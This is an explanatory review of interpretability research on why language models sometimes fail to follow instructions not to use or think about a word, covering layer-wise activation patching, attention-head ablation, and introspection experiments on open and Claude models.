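Greater attention to the forbidden word than to "Do not" cannot explain why some bans failed. Attention is the mechanism by which a model draws information from earlier tokens. The model gave more attention to the forbidden word in 90% of the failures, but also in 93% of the successes.

Priming has better support. The ban raised the forbidden word's probability in 27% of failures and 13% of successes. In another 40% of failures, it lowered the probability by more than 10 points but not by enough, and in the remaining 33% it made little difference. So in most failures, the ban had too little effect rather than backfiring. Where it did backfire, merely mentioning the word may have been the cause, since Rana did not test a prompt that mentioned the word without forbidding it.

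To find where successes and failures diverged, Rana estimated what the model would have answered after each layer. The forbidden word became likely only in the last six layers. For questions with a P₀ of at least 80%, the word's final probability without the ban was about 93% to 94% in both successes and failures. With the ban, it was 86% in failures and 22% in successes. In these layers, attention pushed against the word, while the feed-forward networks, which process each token position separately, pushed towards it. At the last layer, the push towards the word was stronger in failures than in successes, and the push against it was weaker.

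These comparisons are correlational, so Rana also changed the model's activations directly. For 250 questions, half of them failures, Rana ran the prompt with the ban but replaced the activations at one layer with those from the run without the ban. Rana did this only at the last position in the prompt, where the model's answer is determined.

| Layers replaced, one at a time (numbered from 0) | Change in the word's probability, successes | Change, failures |
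|---|---|---|
| 0–17 | less than 1 point | less than 1 point |
| 20–23 | +1 to +6 points | −5 to −14 points |
| 24–25 | +2 to +7 points | −14 to −15 points |
| 26–27 | +24 to +38 points | −11 to −14 points |

This confirms that the late activations carry the ban's effect. The largest change is less informative than the smaller ones, because the model computes its answer directly from the activations after layer 27, so replacing them restores the answer it would have given without the ban. In the successes, replacing the activations after layer 25 undid very little of the suppression. The last two layers must have been able to suppress the word again, using information about the ban stored at earlier positions. In the failures, the word's extra probability was already present by about layer 24.

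The interventions therefore show where the ban takes effect, but not where the model represents the content of "do not use this word". Replacing activations at the positions of the ban's words might show this. The results also come from one model and one-word answers, whereas in a longer response a model can often rephrase to avoid a forbidden word.

In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) tested how nine open models respond to an instruction not to mention a word. The models had up to about 20 billion parameters, and some were base models. The researchers placed up to 1,024 tokens of other text after the instruction, then measured the word's probability. In most models, the word was more likely soon after the instruction than after the longest texts, especially when the text in between was on a related topic. GPT-OSS-20B showed little or none of this effect.

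Mann and colleagues liken the rebound to people's difficulty in suppressing a thought. But their main measure compares a recent ban with a distant one, and a word that the prompt only mentioned would probably also become less likely as more text followed it. Their other comparison leaves out the ban, so neither comparison separates the effect of forbidding the word from the effect of naming it.

They also disabled attention heads (the separate units that make up attention) one at a time. About 27% of the heads made the forbidden word more likely, and 30% made it less likely. Just 15 to 20 heads accounted for at least 80% of the rebound. The heads that most increased the word's likelihood were in layers 12 to 17. Rana instead found the decisive differences in the last six layers, and replacing one layer's attention output had only small effects. The two studies used different prompts and measures,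 so it is unclear whether they found different mechanisms.

### Instructions that change only the activations

Most of this research uses small open models, partly because outside researchers cannot inspect the activations of most leading commercial models. Companies can study their own models. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gave Anthropic's Claude models a sentence to write and told them either to think or not to think about an unrelated word while writing it. A model that copies the sentence correctly produces the same text in both cases, so any difference can appear only in its activations. The word's representation was stronger when the models were told to think about it.

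*Internal state control is a general property of LLMs* repeated the experiment on 14 open models with between 270 million and 235 billion parameters. The researchers computed a vector for each word from a prompt asking the model to talk about it, then measured how closely the activations matched this vector while the model wrote the sentence. When the models were told to think about the word, the match was above the baseline for unrelated words in every model. When they were told not to think about it, the match was near the baseline but often slightly above it, as one would expect if naming the word in the instruction affected the activations.

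This experiment includes a control that the studies of bans lack, in which some prompts only mentioned the word, for example by remarking that the user does or doesn't often think about it. The difference between the positive and negative versions was much smaller for these remarks than for the instructions. The content of the instruction therefore changed the activations, since neither exposure to the word nor the presence of "don't" can explain the whole result.

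The researchers doubt that this requires the model to monitor its own thinking, because the effect appeared even in the smallest models and showed no clear trend with size. They suggest that the instruction may just mark some tokens as deserving more attention. The model would still be following the instruction's content in a limited sense, since a different instruction produces different activations, but through a much simpler process than the word "think" implies.

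Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses a method called the Jacobian lens, which estimates the words that a model's activations dispose it to say, now or later. Told to count to five and introspect deeply, Claude Sonnet 4.5 only counted, but words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness" ranked high in its activations. The lens also showed the word "damn" when a post-trained model failed to suppress a thought that its instructions had forbidden. This suggests that the model had registered the ban as well as the forbidden word, though it doesn't show that the model was annoyed.
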